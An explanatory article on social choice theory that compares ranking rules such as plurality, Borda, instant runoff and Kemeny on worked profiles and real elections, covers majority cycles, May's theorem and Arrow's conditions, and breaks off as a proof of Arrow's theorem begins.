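# How the design of a ranking rule changes what a group decides

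## What is a ranking rule?

A ranking rule is a method for turning several people's rankings of the same options into a single ranking for the group. Electorates, hiring committees, prize juries and compilers of league tables all use such rules. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists study them in a field called social choice theory. The field is interesting largely because two sensible rules can produce different winners from the same ballots.

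### Options, profiles and rules

An option is anything that people can rank. *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (Zwicker, 2016) opens with the examples of candidates for mayor and different sums to spend on a new firehouse. In welfare economics, an option may be a whole distribution of income. Most of the literature calls options "alternatives".

A ranking orders the options from best to worst. It must be complete, meaning that it places one of any two options above the other, and transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Some authors let voters rank two options as equally good, but strict rankings, which don't allow ties, keep the arithmetic simple and lose little. A profile lists every voter's ranking. Most rules in use are anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Under these rules, the result depends only on how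 many voters submitted each ranking.

A ranking rule is a function that assigns one group ranking, possibly with ties, to every possible profile. The economist Kenneth Arrow called such a function a social welfare function. A choice rule assigns every profile a winner instead of a ranking. Researchers also call it a social choice function or a voting rule.

A town electing a mayor needs only a winner. A hiring committee needs a ranking if it plans to offer the job to its second choice when the first declines, and so does anyone who publishes a list of the best journals. Every ranking rule gives a choice rule, because one can take the option at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that the reverse does not generally hold, since knowing who wins on every profile does not determine who comes second. The field's two best-known theorems also differ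 in this respect. Arrow's theorem is about ranking rules, while Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem on voters who misreport their rankings is about choice rules.

A rule is a function, so two counting procedures that give the same result on every profile are the same rule, even if their steps differ. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and a choice rule may name any of three winners for each of these profiles. That makes 3 to the power of 216 possible choice rules, a number with more than a hundred digits. Most of them are absurd. One always elects A, for example, and another always elects the second voter's first choice, regardless of the other votes. Theorists narrow the rules to a handful by listing properties that a rule ought to have, but some of those properties conflict.

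A ranking records the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength. A voter who slightly prefers A to B submits the same ballot as one who strongly prefers A. Arrow accepted this limit deliberately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, and so thought a rule could not make use of information about strength of feeling. Other methods use different ballots, which ask voters to grade the options or list all those they approve of.

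### The main rules on one profile

The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) adapts an example that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1788. In the adapted version, eleven voters rank three candidates.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Peter | Paul | James |
| 3 | Paul | James | Peter |
| 2 | Paul | Peter | James |
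| 2 | James | Peter | Paul |

Plurality, the most widely used rule, gives an option one point for each first place and none for any other place. Paul gets 5 points, Peter 4 and James 2, so the group ranking is Paul, Peter, James.

The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option below it on a ballot. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Paul gets 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14 points, Peter 12 and James 7. The order is the same as under plurality, though the Borda rule also counts second places.

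Both are positional rules. A positional rule fixes a number of points for each place on the ballot, never more for a lower place than for a higher one and more for the first place than for the last, and orders the options by their totals. If *w*ₖ is the number of points for place *k*, and *n*ₖ(x) is the number of voters who put option x in that place, then

score(x) = *w*₁*n*₁(x) + *w*₂*n*₂(x) + … + *w*ₘ*n*ₘ(x),

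where *m* is the number of options. Plurality uses the points (1, 0, …, 0) and the Borda rule (*m* − 1, *m* − 2, …, 0). A rule known as anti-plurality gives one point for every place except the last. Formula One motor racing supplies a less obvious case: each race acts as a voter that ranks the drivers, with 25 points for a win, 18 for second place, 15 for third and so on down to a single point for tenth.

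With three options, one can rescale any positional rule so that a first place earns 1 point, a last place 0, and a second place some number *s* between 0 and 1. Plurality has *s* = 0, and the Borda rule has *s* = ½. In the example, Paul scores 5 + 4*s*, Peter 4 + 4*s*, and James 2 + 3*s*. Paul leads Peter by one point whatever the value of *s*, so every positional rule makes Paul the winner on these ballots.

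Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of that option's ballots to the highest-ranked remaining option on the ballot, and repeats this until one option has a majority. James has the fewest first places and is eliminated. Both of James's voters ranked Peter second, so Peter now has 6 ballots to Paul's 5 and wins. Americans often call this method ranked-choice voting. It is also called the alternative vote or the Hare rule, named after a nineteenth-century English reformer.

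Instant runoff is a choice rule, and it shows why such a rule does not determine the lower places. Suppose that 100 voters choose among Top, Centre and Bottom, which receive 40, 26 and 34 first places. Centre's voters divide equally in their second choices, and all the other voters put Centre second. Centre is eliminated first, and Top then beats Bottom by 53 to 47. Two ways of extending this choice rule to a full ranking disagree about second place. Ranking by order of elimination puts Bottom second, because Bottom lasted longer than Centre. But if one removes Top and counts the same ballots again, Centre beats Bottom by 66 to 34 and takes second place.

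Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time and does not use their places. It ranks one option above another if more voters prefer the first than prefer the second. In the example with eleven voters, Peter beats both Paul and James by 6 to 5, and Paul beats James by 9 to 2, so the order is Peter, Paul, James. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, compared one at a time. Peter is the Condorcet winner here, and no profile can have more than one.

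An option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it receives in all its pairwise contests. Paul gets 5 votes against Peter and 9 against James, which again makes 14. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Condorcet asked how many contests an option wins, while Jean-Charles de Borda, who invented the rule, also took account of the margins. Paul's large win over James outweighs his narrow loss to Peter in Borda's count but not in Condorcet's.

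The Kemeny rule finds a compromise between rankings, which requires a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The Kemeny distance is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite order. In an example from *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*, the ranking *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ is at distance 1 from *a*₂, *a*₁, *a*₃, because the two differ only in the order of *a*₁ and *a*₂. It is at distance 2 from *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₁, which also reverses *a*₁ and *a*₃. With three options, the greatest possible distance is 3, between a ranking and its reverse. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options that turns one ranking into the other.

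The rule then picks the group ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. The ranking Peter, Paul, James matches four ballots exactly. The three ballots with Paul, James, Peter differ from it on two pairs each, which adds 6. The two with Paul, Peter, James differ on one pair each, which adds 2, and the two with James, Peter, Paul differ on two pairs each, which adds 4. Its total distance is therefore 12. The total is 13 for Paul, Peter, James, the order that plurality and the Borda rule produce, and the other four rankings have larger totals. So the Kemeny rule picks Peter, Paul, James.

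This rule would put Peter first in any case, because it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. If a ranking placed the Condorcet winner lower, moving that option to the top would make each changed pair agree with a majority instead of a minority, so the total would fall. The best ranking can be hard to compute. Three options have only 6 possible rankings, but ten have 3,628,800, and no known algorithm finds the best one quickly in every case.

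### The majority cycle

Pairwise majority produced an orderly result above, but it does not always do so. Three voters and three options are enough to break it:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever option the group adopts, two of the three voters would prefer the same other option. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences are not, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

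Pairwise majority is therefore not a ranking rule in the strict sense, because on some profiles it returns a cycle instead of a ranking. The rules that always return a result still produce ties on these three ballots. Plurality gives each option 1 point, and the Borda rule gives each 3. Under the Kemeny rule, the voters' own three rankings tie with a total distance of 4 each, while the other three rankings have 5. No rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can avoid a tie here. Replacing A by B, B by C and C by A throughout gives the same three ballots in a different order, so any reason for choosing A is equally a reason for choosing B. A group that must have one winner needs a tie-break, such as drawing lots or a fixed order of the options.

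When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, a rule has more information for choosing a ranking. Brandt and colleagues add two voters with the ranking James, Peter, Paul to the eleven above. Peter now beats Paul by 8 to 5, Paul beats James by 9 to 4, and James beats Peter by 7 to 6. The Kemeny rule resolves this cycle by overriding the narrowest majority, James over Peter, and returns the ranking Peter, Paul, James, with a total distance of 16.

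How often cycles arise depends on how alike the voters are. If every ranking is equally likely and voters are independent, the chance of a cycle among three options approaches about 8.8 per cent as the electorate grows, and it rises with more options. Real opinions don't fit this assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice reports that even small systematic departures from it can make cycles much less likely. Cycles still occur in real elections. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis City Council, majorities preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab. A 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, also produced a cycle, in which one of the three majorities had a margin of only 48 votes.

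### A short history

In the thirteenth century, the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull proposed deciding church elections by contests between pairs of candidates. In the fifteenth, Nicolas Cusanus proposed a variant of what is now called the Borda rule. The continuous history of voting rules begins in France, where Borda, an engineer, proposed his rule in 1770 as an improvement on plurality. Condorcet defended pairwise majority in a 1785 essay that also describes the majority cycle. Their dispute over whether to rank candidates by position or by pairwise majority is still unresolved. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered many of their ideas in the nineteenth century, and the Scottish economist Duncan Black brought Borda, Condorcet and Dodgson to the attention of modern researchers in the mid-twentieth century.

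Before 1951, writers had mostly proposed a particular rule or criticized someone else's. Arrow instead started with a short list of properties, asked which rules have all of them, and proved that with three or more options no rule does. John Kemeny defined his rule in 1959. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a comparable result about honesty. If a choice rule always names a single winner, can elect any of three or more options, and is not decided by one voter alone, then on some profile a voter does better by reporting a false ranking. In the late 1980s computer scientists began to study how long it takes to compute a rule's result and how long it would take a voter to find a false ranking that would help them.

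### How a rule affects a group

A ranking rule affects the result partly through how it counts the ballots. With the eleven ballots above, Paul wins under plurality and Peter wins under instant runoff. Voters who know the rule may also change what they report. Under the Borda rule, if the four voters who favour Peter falsely put Paul last, the scores become Peter 12, James 11 and Paul 10, and Peter wins. Publishing a ranking can also affect later ones, because readers of a list of journals or web pages may look first at the items near the top, and what they find there influences how they rank next time.

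## How much can the rule alone change the result?

Every positional rule produces the same group ranking from the eleven ballots above. On other ballots, these rules can disagree. A 23-voter example from WhyDoMath's *Same Ballet Many Outcomes*, a teaching page on voting, yields four different group rankings, two of which are exact opposites.

### One profile, four rankings

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
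|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 5 | A | C | B |
| 8 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Of 23 voters, 9 put A first and 14 put A last. B has 8 first places and 10 second places, while C has 6 first places and 13 second places. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place *s* points and a third place nothing, A scores 9, B scores 8 + 10*s* and C scores 6 + 13*s*.

Under plurality, where *s* = 0, the order is A, B, C. As *s* rises, B and C gain points, but A stays at 9 because nobody puts A second. B overtakes A at *s* = 0.1. C overtakes A at *s* = 3/13, or about 0.23, and B at *s* = 2/3.

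| Points for a second place | Group ranking | Example | Totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | A, B, C | plurality (*s* = 0) | 9, 8, 6 |
| 0.1 to 3/13 | B, A, C | *s* = 0.2 | 9, 10, 8.6 |
| 3/13 to 2/3 | B, C, A | Borda rule (*s* = ½) | 9, 13, 12.5 |
| above 2/3 | C, B, A | anti-plurality (*s* = 1) | 9, 18, 19 |

Two options tie at each of the three boundary values. Plurality and anti-plurality, which favours the option with the fewest last places, give exactly opposite rankings. The voters' preferences are the same in every row, and only the value of a second place changes.

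The other rules favour B. Fourteen of the 23 voters prefer B to A, fourteen prefer C to A, and twelve prefer B to C. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, and pairwise majority, the Borda rule and the Kemeny rule all give the order B, C, A. Instant runoff eliminates C, whose six voters all put B second, and B then beats A by 14 to 9.

With slightly different ballots, the rules no longer agree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks A > B > C, seven rank A > C > B, seven rank B > C > A and six rank C > B > A. Plurality ranks the options A > B > C, with 8, 7 and 6 first places. Pairwise majorities give the reverse order, since C beats both A and B, and B beats A. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, but instant runoff eliminates it in the first round and elects B. The three rules elect three different options from the same 21 ballots.

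### Why the possibilities are so many

With three options, a profile can produce at most four strict rankings under positional rules. Each option's total is a straight line when plotted against *s*, and two different lines cross at most once. Three options make three pairs, so the order can change at most three times as *s* goes from 0 to 1.

In *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, Saari used geometry to show that with *m* options, a single profile can yield up to *m*! − (*m* − 1)! of the *m*! possible strict rankings as the points vary. That maximum is 4 for three options, 18 for four, 96 for five and 3,265,920 for ten.

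The case of four options shows where the formula comes from. A positional rule now has two free numbers, the points for second place and the points for third, so each rule is a point on a plane. The rules under which two particular options tie form a straight line. Four options make six pairs, so there are six lines, and the group ranking changes only where one crosses a line. Six lines can divide a plane into at most 22 regions. But a rule that ties A with B and B with C must also tie A with C, so the three lines for A, B and C meet at a single point, which reduces the maximum by one. The same happens for each of the four sets of three options, leaving at most 22 − 4 = 18 regions. A similar count in more dimensions gives the general formula.

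A profile can produce the maximum number of rankings only if the options' totals stay close together under many different sets of points, so that a modest change in the points can reverse the order of any pair. With ten options, the ballots in such a profile rule out only one possible ranking in ten, and the choice of points determines which of the others results.

There is also a simple test for whether the choice of points can change the result on a given profile. Every positional rule is a weighted average of the rules that give one point to each of the first *k* places, so an option that leads under all of those rules leads under every positional rule. With three options, those rules are plurality and anti-plurality, and if the two give the same order, every positional rule does too.

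Pairwise majority has no points to adjust, but the patterns it can produce are even less restricted. In 1953 McGarvey proved that for any list of pairwise results, such as A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, some profile produces exactly that list. For each pair in which *x* should beat *y*, the proof adds two voters. One ranks *x* first, *y* second and the remaining options below them in some order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse order, then *x*, then *y*. Both prefer *x* to *y*, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Each desired majority therefore has a margin of two votes.

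For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the recipe produces the three ballots of the majority cycle described earlier, each twice. Ten options make 45 pairs, so 90 voters are enough to produce any pattern. Ten options have about 35 trillion possible patterns, of which only 3,628,800 are rankings and all the others contain a cycle.

### How often a Condorcet winner exists

Saari's and McGarvey's theorems prove that awkward profiles exist, but not that voters often produce them. Governments and associations have published enough ranked ballots to check how often they do. The largest recent count is in *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), which tests a new ranking rule on real profiles.

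| Ballots | Number of elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia, state and local | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The American figures include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Most of the Scottish contests fill several seats at once. The online poll averages cover only polls that had a Condorcet winner.

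The polls come from a free website where anyone can set up a vote, and they differ from public elections mainly in having few voters and many options. With only a few dozen voters, an exact tie between two leading options is quite likely, which is enough to leave the poll without a Condorcet winner. More options also mean more contests that the leading option might lose. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the website, found a Condorcet winner in 83 per cent of the non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300. The large polls thus have a Condorcet winner about as often as public elections do, which suggests that the number of voters explains most of the difference and the non-political subjects explain little of it.

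If voters ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would rise with the number of voters, from 5.6 per cent with three voters towards the 8.8 per cent mentioned earlier. Large groups of real voters have fewer cycles than small ones because real opinions share some structure, which may not show in a small sample.

Cycles are also rare in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, in which about 1,730 people per election rated the parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared the options pair by pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. Even that cycle is doubtful, because it was absent from about 70 per cent of the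 10,000 new samples they drew from the Peruvian respondents. Across all the elections, five of the 8,099 sets of three options they examined had cycles.

They suggest that political ideology explains why cycles are rare. If all voters see the parties on one line from left to right and prefer parties closer to their own position, the middle voter's favorite party beats every other party. In their data, people rate a party lower the further it stands from them on a left-right scale. But they could not test whether this prevents cycles, because they had almost no elections with cycles to compare with the rest.

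### How often the rules disagree

A Condorcet winner can lose an election. Barbaro and Kurella found that the liberal party Democrats 66 was the Condorcet winner in the Netherlands in 2010, although it came sixth with 7 per cent of the vote. Supporters of larger parties tended to prefer it to the other large parties, but a count of first choices shows almost none of that support.

Disagreements over a single winner are less common in American elections, but their frequency depends a good deal on which two rules are compared. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, cite earlier work by David McCune and Lori McCune in which plurality and one version of the Borda rule elected the same candidate about 76 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any pair of rules. Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 elections from 2004 to 2023, of which 419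 had a Condorcet winner. Five versions of the Borda rule, with different points or different treatments of incomplete ballots, failed to elect that candidate in 2.6 to 5.5 per cent of cases. All five agreed on the winner in 384 elections, or 91 per cent.

In a similar set of American elections that Fox and Bruyns cite, instant runoff missed the Condorcet winner less often, in 1.1 per cent of elections. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 real elections, also concludes that instant runoff and rules that always elect a Condorcet winner agree in the overwhelming majority of cases.

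These averages include many elections that nearly any rule would decide the same way. In 228 of Fox and Bruyns's 421 elections, one candidate had more than half of the first-place votes. Such a candidate wins under plurality and instant runoff and is also the Condorcet winner, so those rules cannot disagree. The choice of rule matters in the remaining elections. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) compared counting methods on 625 sets of ballots, including 77 from Major League Baseball awards, and found that disagreements become more likely as an election approaches a tie.

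When no Condorcet winner exists, even rules designed to respect majorities need a further principle. Todd and Volić applied three established rules of this kind to the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner, and apart from two ties the three always elected the same candidate. Their own rule, which also depends on how heavily each candidate beats the weaker ones, gave the same result as the others in only six of the 16. In the 2021 Minneapolis race described earlier, their rule and all five versions of the Borda rule elect Yusra Arab, while plurality, instant runoff and the three established rules elect Robin Wonsley.

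### Burlington and Alaska

Instant runoff and pairwise majority give different winners in two American elections. In March 2009 the city of Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff. Of the five candidates, the Republican Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes and would have won under plurality. Instant runoff elected Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent. But Todd and Volić report that majorities preferred the Democrat Andy Montroll to each of the other four candidates. All five of Fox and Bruyns's versions of the Borda rule also elect Montroll. As in the 21-voter example, plurality, instant runoff and pairwise majority each give a different winner.

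Alaska used instant runoff for the first time in August 2022, to fill its seat in the US House of Representatives after the death of Don Young. The Democrat Mary Peltola faced two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Fox and Bruyns give the ballots in full, leaving out write-in candidates:

| First choice | No second choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | All first choices |
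|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 23,650 | 47,407 | 4,699 | – | 75,756 |
| Palin | 21,177 | 34,155 | – | 3,678 | 59,010 |
| Begich | 11,181 | – | 27,165 | 15,488 | 53,834 |

Begich had the fewest first choices, so instant runoff eliminated him. More of his voters turned to Palin than to Peltola, but not enough for Palin to catch up, and Peltola won the final round by 91,244 to 86,175. Begich would have beaten either opponent in a two-way race. He would have had 87,989 votes to Peltola's 79,434, counting his own voters and the Palin voters who ranked him second. Against Palin, he would have had 101,241 votes to 63,709, largely because so many Peltola voters ranked him second.

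The Alaskan ballots can also produce three of the six possible rankings, and two different winners, under different positional rules. Suppose a voter who names only one candidate splits the second-place points equally between the other two. Plurality then gives the order Peltola, Palin, Begich. Begich passes Palin once a second place is worth more than about 0.09 of a first, and he passes Peltola at about 0.32. The Borda rule sets the value at ½, so it elects Begich.

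McCune and Wilson (2026) state in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that, with three candidates, instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first places. A Condorcet winner who survives the first round faces one opponent in the last round and by definition beats that opponent. In the usual form of this failure, which political scientists call a centre squeeze, two candidates on either side of a moderate take most of the first places, and the moderate is eliminated first despite being almost everyone's second choice. A later section discusses whether the moderate should have won, as part of the dispute between counting by position and counting by pairwise majority.

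### Can instant runoff elect the least popular candidate?

McCune and Wilson ask whether a rule can elect the worst candidate. Instant runoff cannot, for some meanings of "worst". It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes in the first round. It also cannot elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest, because the last round is itself a pairwise contest.

Instant runoff can elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score or the most last-place rankings. McCune and Wilson give an example with 19 voters, in which six rank the candidates A, B, C, eight rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. Instant runoff eliminates C, and A then beats B by 10 to 9. But A has the lowest Borda score, with 16 points to B's 23 and C's 18, and nine voters rank A last, more than rank either B or C last. The majorities form a cycle, so each candidate loses to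 one of the others.

To estimate how often this happens, McCune and Wilson calculated exact or near-exact probabilities for three-candidate elections. If every ranking is equally likely, instant runoff elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score in about 2.8 per cent of large elections, and the one with the most last places in about 7.2 per cent. They also simulated elections by placing voters and candidates on a line or a plane and having each voter rank the candidates by distance. On a line, instant runoff never elects the candidate with the most last places if every ballot is complete. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so more than half of the voters must rank the same outer candidate last, and that candidate loses both pairwise contests. On a plane with sharply separated groups of voters, the candidate with the lowest Borda score won 12 per cent of the time.

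For real elections with more than three candidates, McCune and Wilson ran instant runoff until three remained. They then completed ballots that named only one of the three by following the second choices of voters with the same favourite. The instant-runoff winner had the lowest Borda score in 1 of 401 American elections, 1 of 325 Australian ones and 17 of 1,128 Scottish ones. The winner had the most last places more often, in 11 American elections, 19 Australian ones and 101 Scottish ones (9 per cent). Much of the Scottish figure reflects parties that run several candidates for several seats. When McCune and Wilson kept only one candidate from each party, the number fell from 101 to 38.

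McCune and Wilson conclude that such results are generally rare, and for the Borda score they clearly are. The figures for last places are harder to call negligible, but they are weaker evidence of a fault, because a candidate can have more than half of the first places and still have the most last places. This can happen if all the remaining voters rank her last and her supporters split their last places among the other candidates. Plurality and pairwise majority would elect her too.

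### Stability when the voters change

A rule can also affect how much a ranking depends on which voters take part. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, tested this on 25 American municipal elections held between 2008 and 2012, with 4 to 25 candidates and between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. They randomly split each election's voters into two groups, ranked the candidates for each group under the same rule, and measured the Kemeny distance between the two rankings, counting a tie as half a disagreement. They repeated this ten times for each election and averaged the distances.

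In 21 of the 25 elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both groups every time, though it was not always the same rule. Instant runoff, which all of these cities used, was the least stable rule in some of the elections. This may be because its lower places depend on the order of elimination, which a few first-choice votes for weak candidates can change. Elections with many candidates were unstable under every rule because they have more pairs of candidates that can switch order.

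A stable rule can still choose badly. A rule that always ranked the candidates alphabetically would be perfectly stable but would ignore the voters. Berker and colleagues therefore compare only rules that treat all candidates alike and all voters alike. Their results concern whole rankings, so an unstable rule might still have produced the same winner for both groups.

### Strategic and incomplete ballots

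Nearly all of these comparisons take ballots that people cast under one rule and count them under another. This is a fair way to show that the rules can produce different results from the same ballots, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen if a city changed its rule. Calia and colleagues warn that voters might choose differently if they had only one vote. For example, a supporter of a small party can safely rank it first under instant runoff if she expects her vote to pass to a larger party, but she may abandon it under plurality. Fox and Bruyns likewise acknowledge that instant runoff voters might have ranked the candidates differently under a rule that gives points. The parties might also have nominated different candidates.

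Voters might not vote sincerely even under the rule in force, and no one can tell from a ballot whether its voter did. Barbaro and Kurella used survey ratings partly for this reason, since a respondent gains nothing by misreporting how much she likes a party. But they assume that a person who rates one party and not another prefers the one she rated, and they treat each country as a single district.

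Incomplete ballots can also affect the result. Many voters name only one or two candidates, and some cities limit how many they may name. Minneapolis, for example, allows three. Dickerson, Martin and McCune point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* that such a limit can change the winner even when voters' preferences stay the same. A voter may stop early because she thinks the remaining candidates are equally bad, does not know them, or has run out of spaces. In simulations based on survey data, *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) finds that the differences between instant runoff and rules that elect Condorcet winners largely disappear when incomplete ballots are included. The rules may therefore agree in real elections partly because many voters do not rank every candidate.

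Anyone counting ballots by points has to decide how to score the candidates a voter leaves unranked, and this decision can determine who wins. Suppose a voter ranks three of five candidates, and a full ballot gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. One version of the Borda rule gives her three choices 5, 4 and 3 points and the others nothing. A second gives her choices only 3, 2 and 1 points, to encourage voters to rank every candidate. A third gives her choices 5, 4 and 3 points and divides the remaining 3 points equally between the two candidates she left out.

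Fox and Bruyns found a 2022 election for the Alaska House of Representatives in which Sarah Vance had 52 per cent of the first places. She wins under the first version of the Borda rule but loses to Louis Flora under the second and third. A 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, is stranger because it had only two candidates. Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas 11,358, so almost any rule would elect Aguilar. But the first version of the Borda rule gives Thomas 30,286 points to Aguilar's 30,226, because more of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's left the other name off their ballots.

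The frequency of bad results also depends on how many points a candidate gets when a voter leaves her off the ballot. In the 1,128 Scottish elections, using the ballots as cast, McCune and Wilson found that instant runoff elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score 10 times if such a candidate gets no points, 4 times if she gets half a point and 57 times if she gets a full point. In the 2021 Minneapolis race, once only three candidates remain, Wonsley has the lowest Borda score if candidates left off a ballot get no points, Cam Gordon if they get half a point and Arab if they get a full point.

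## Which requirements on a ranking rule conflict with one another?

When voters submit complete ballots ranking two options, plurality, the Borda rule, instant runoff and the Kemeny rule all pick the one more voters prefer, but they can disagree when there are three. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that meets a few modest requirements. Arrow had shown a year earlier that no rule for three or more options can meet a list of requirements that looks just as modest.

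### May's theorem

Suppose a group must choose between x and y. Each voter prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and the result is x, y or a tie. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule gives exactly one result for every profile.
- It is anonymous, so swapping ballots between voters does not change the result.
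- It is neutral between the options, so if every voter reverses her preference, the result reverses too.
- It is positively responsive, so if the result is x or a tie and one voter then moves towards x, the result is x.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers on each side matter. Suppose that equal numbers prefer x and y, and that the rule picks x. If every voter reverses her preference, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But the numbers on each side have not changed, so the rule must still pick x. An equal split can therefore only produce a tie. Now suppose that x leads by one vote. If one of x's supporters became indifferent, the sides would be equal and the result would be a tie, so her support must break the tie in x's favour. The same reasoning extends the result to larger leads, one vote at a time, and neutrality gives the matching result for y.

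*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) shows that none of the four conditions is redundant by giving, for each, a rule that breaks only that condition. A rule that names both options as winners after an equal split does not give a single result. Counting one voter's ballot twice breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for only one of the options breaks neutrality. Requiring unanimity, and declaring a tie otherwise, breaks positive responsiveness.

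May suggested that his result also covered more than two options, because a group can compare options two at a time. Arrow objected that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive. If a group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, comparing pairs does not determine which of the three it should adopt. He added that with three or more options, plurality and the Borda rule also meet May's conditions, so the conditions no longer identify a single rule.

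### Arrow's conditions

Arrow's list does not include anonymity or neutrality. It has five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every profile allowed | The rule returns a result for every possible profile. | A group can adopt the rule before anyone knows how people will vote. |
| Complete and transitive group ranking | The result orders or ties any two options. If x is at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. | The group always has a best option, or several tied for best, whatever order it compares them in. |
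| Unanimity | If every voter puts x above y, so does the group ranking. | The result respects any preference that all the voters share. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | If every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the group ranking orders x and y the same way in both. | Opinions about a third option cannot reverse the order of x and y. |
| No dictator | There is no voter whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever the profile. | The result does not simply follow one person's ballot. |

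By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two voters. The definition of a ranking rule already includes the first two conditions, but stating them separately lets the reader see what happens without them. The Borda rule violates only IIA, and pairwise majority violates only transitivity.

The ban on dictators is much weaker than anonymity. A committee could give its chair three votes and every other member one, and it would still satisfy the ban if the others could outvote the chair. A dictator here is anyone whose preferences the group ranking always matches, for whatever reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Under majority rule Zelig always wins, so he is a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only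 follows. Someone like Zelig cannot be a dictator if the rule must handle every profile, because a dictator must then prevail even when everyone else disagrees.

### What IIA rules out

The 23-voter profile from the previous section shows how a common rule breaks IIA. Plurality puts A above B by 9 first places to 8. If C withdraws, C's six supporters, who all rank B second, move to B, and B beats A by 14 to 9.

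Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) compares two sets of ballots over the same options, so it does not mention withdrawal. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) applies it to withdrawal by treating a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. If all 23 voters move C to the bottom of their ballots, nine rank the candidates A, B, C and fourteen rank them B, A, C. No voter has changed her order of A and B, but plurality now ranks B above A instead of A above B.

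C is a spoiler in this example, because C cannot win but changes who does. Maskin regards protection against spoilers as the main justification for IIA. Arrow illustrated IIA with a candidate who dies after the vote, whose place on the ballots should not affect the choice among the survivors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's example does not quite fit his condition, because the available options change while the voters' preferences stay the same.

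### A proof of Arrow's theorem

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof that follows one option, here B, as voters move it from the bottom of their ballots to the top. The proof shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions must have a dictator.

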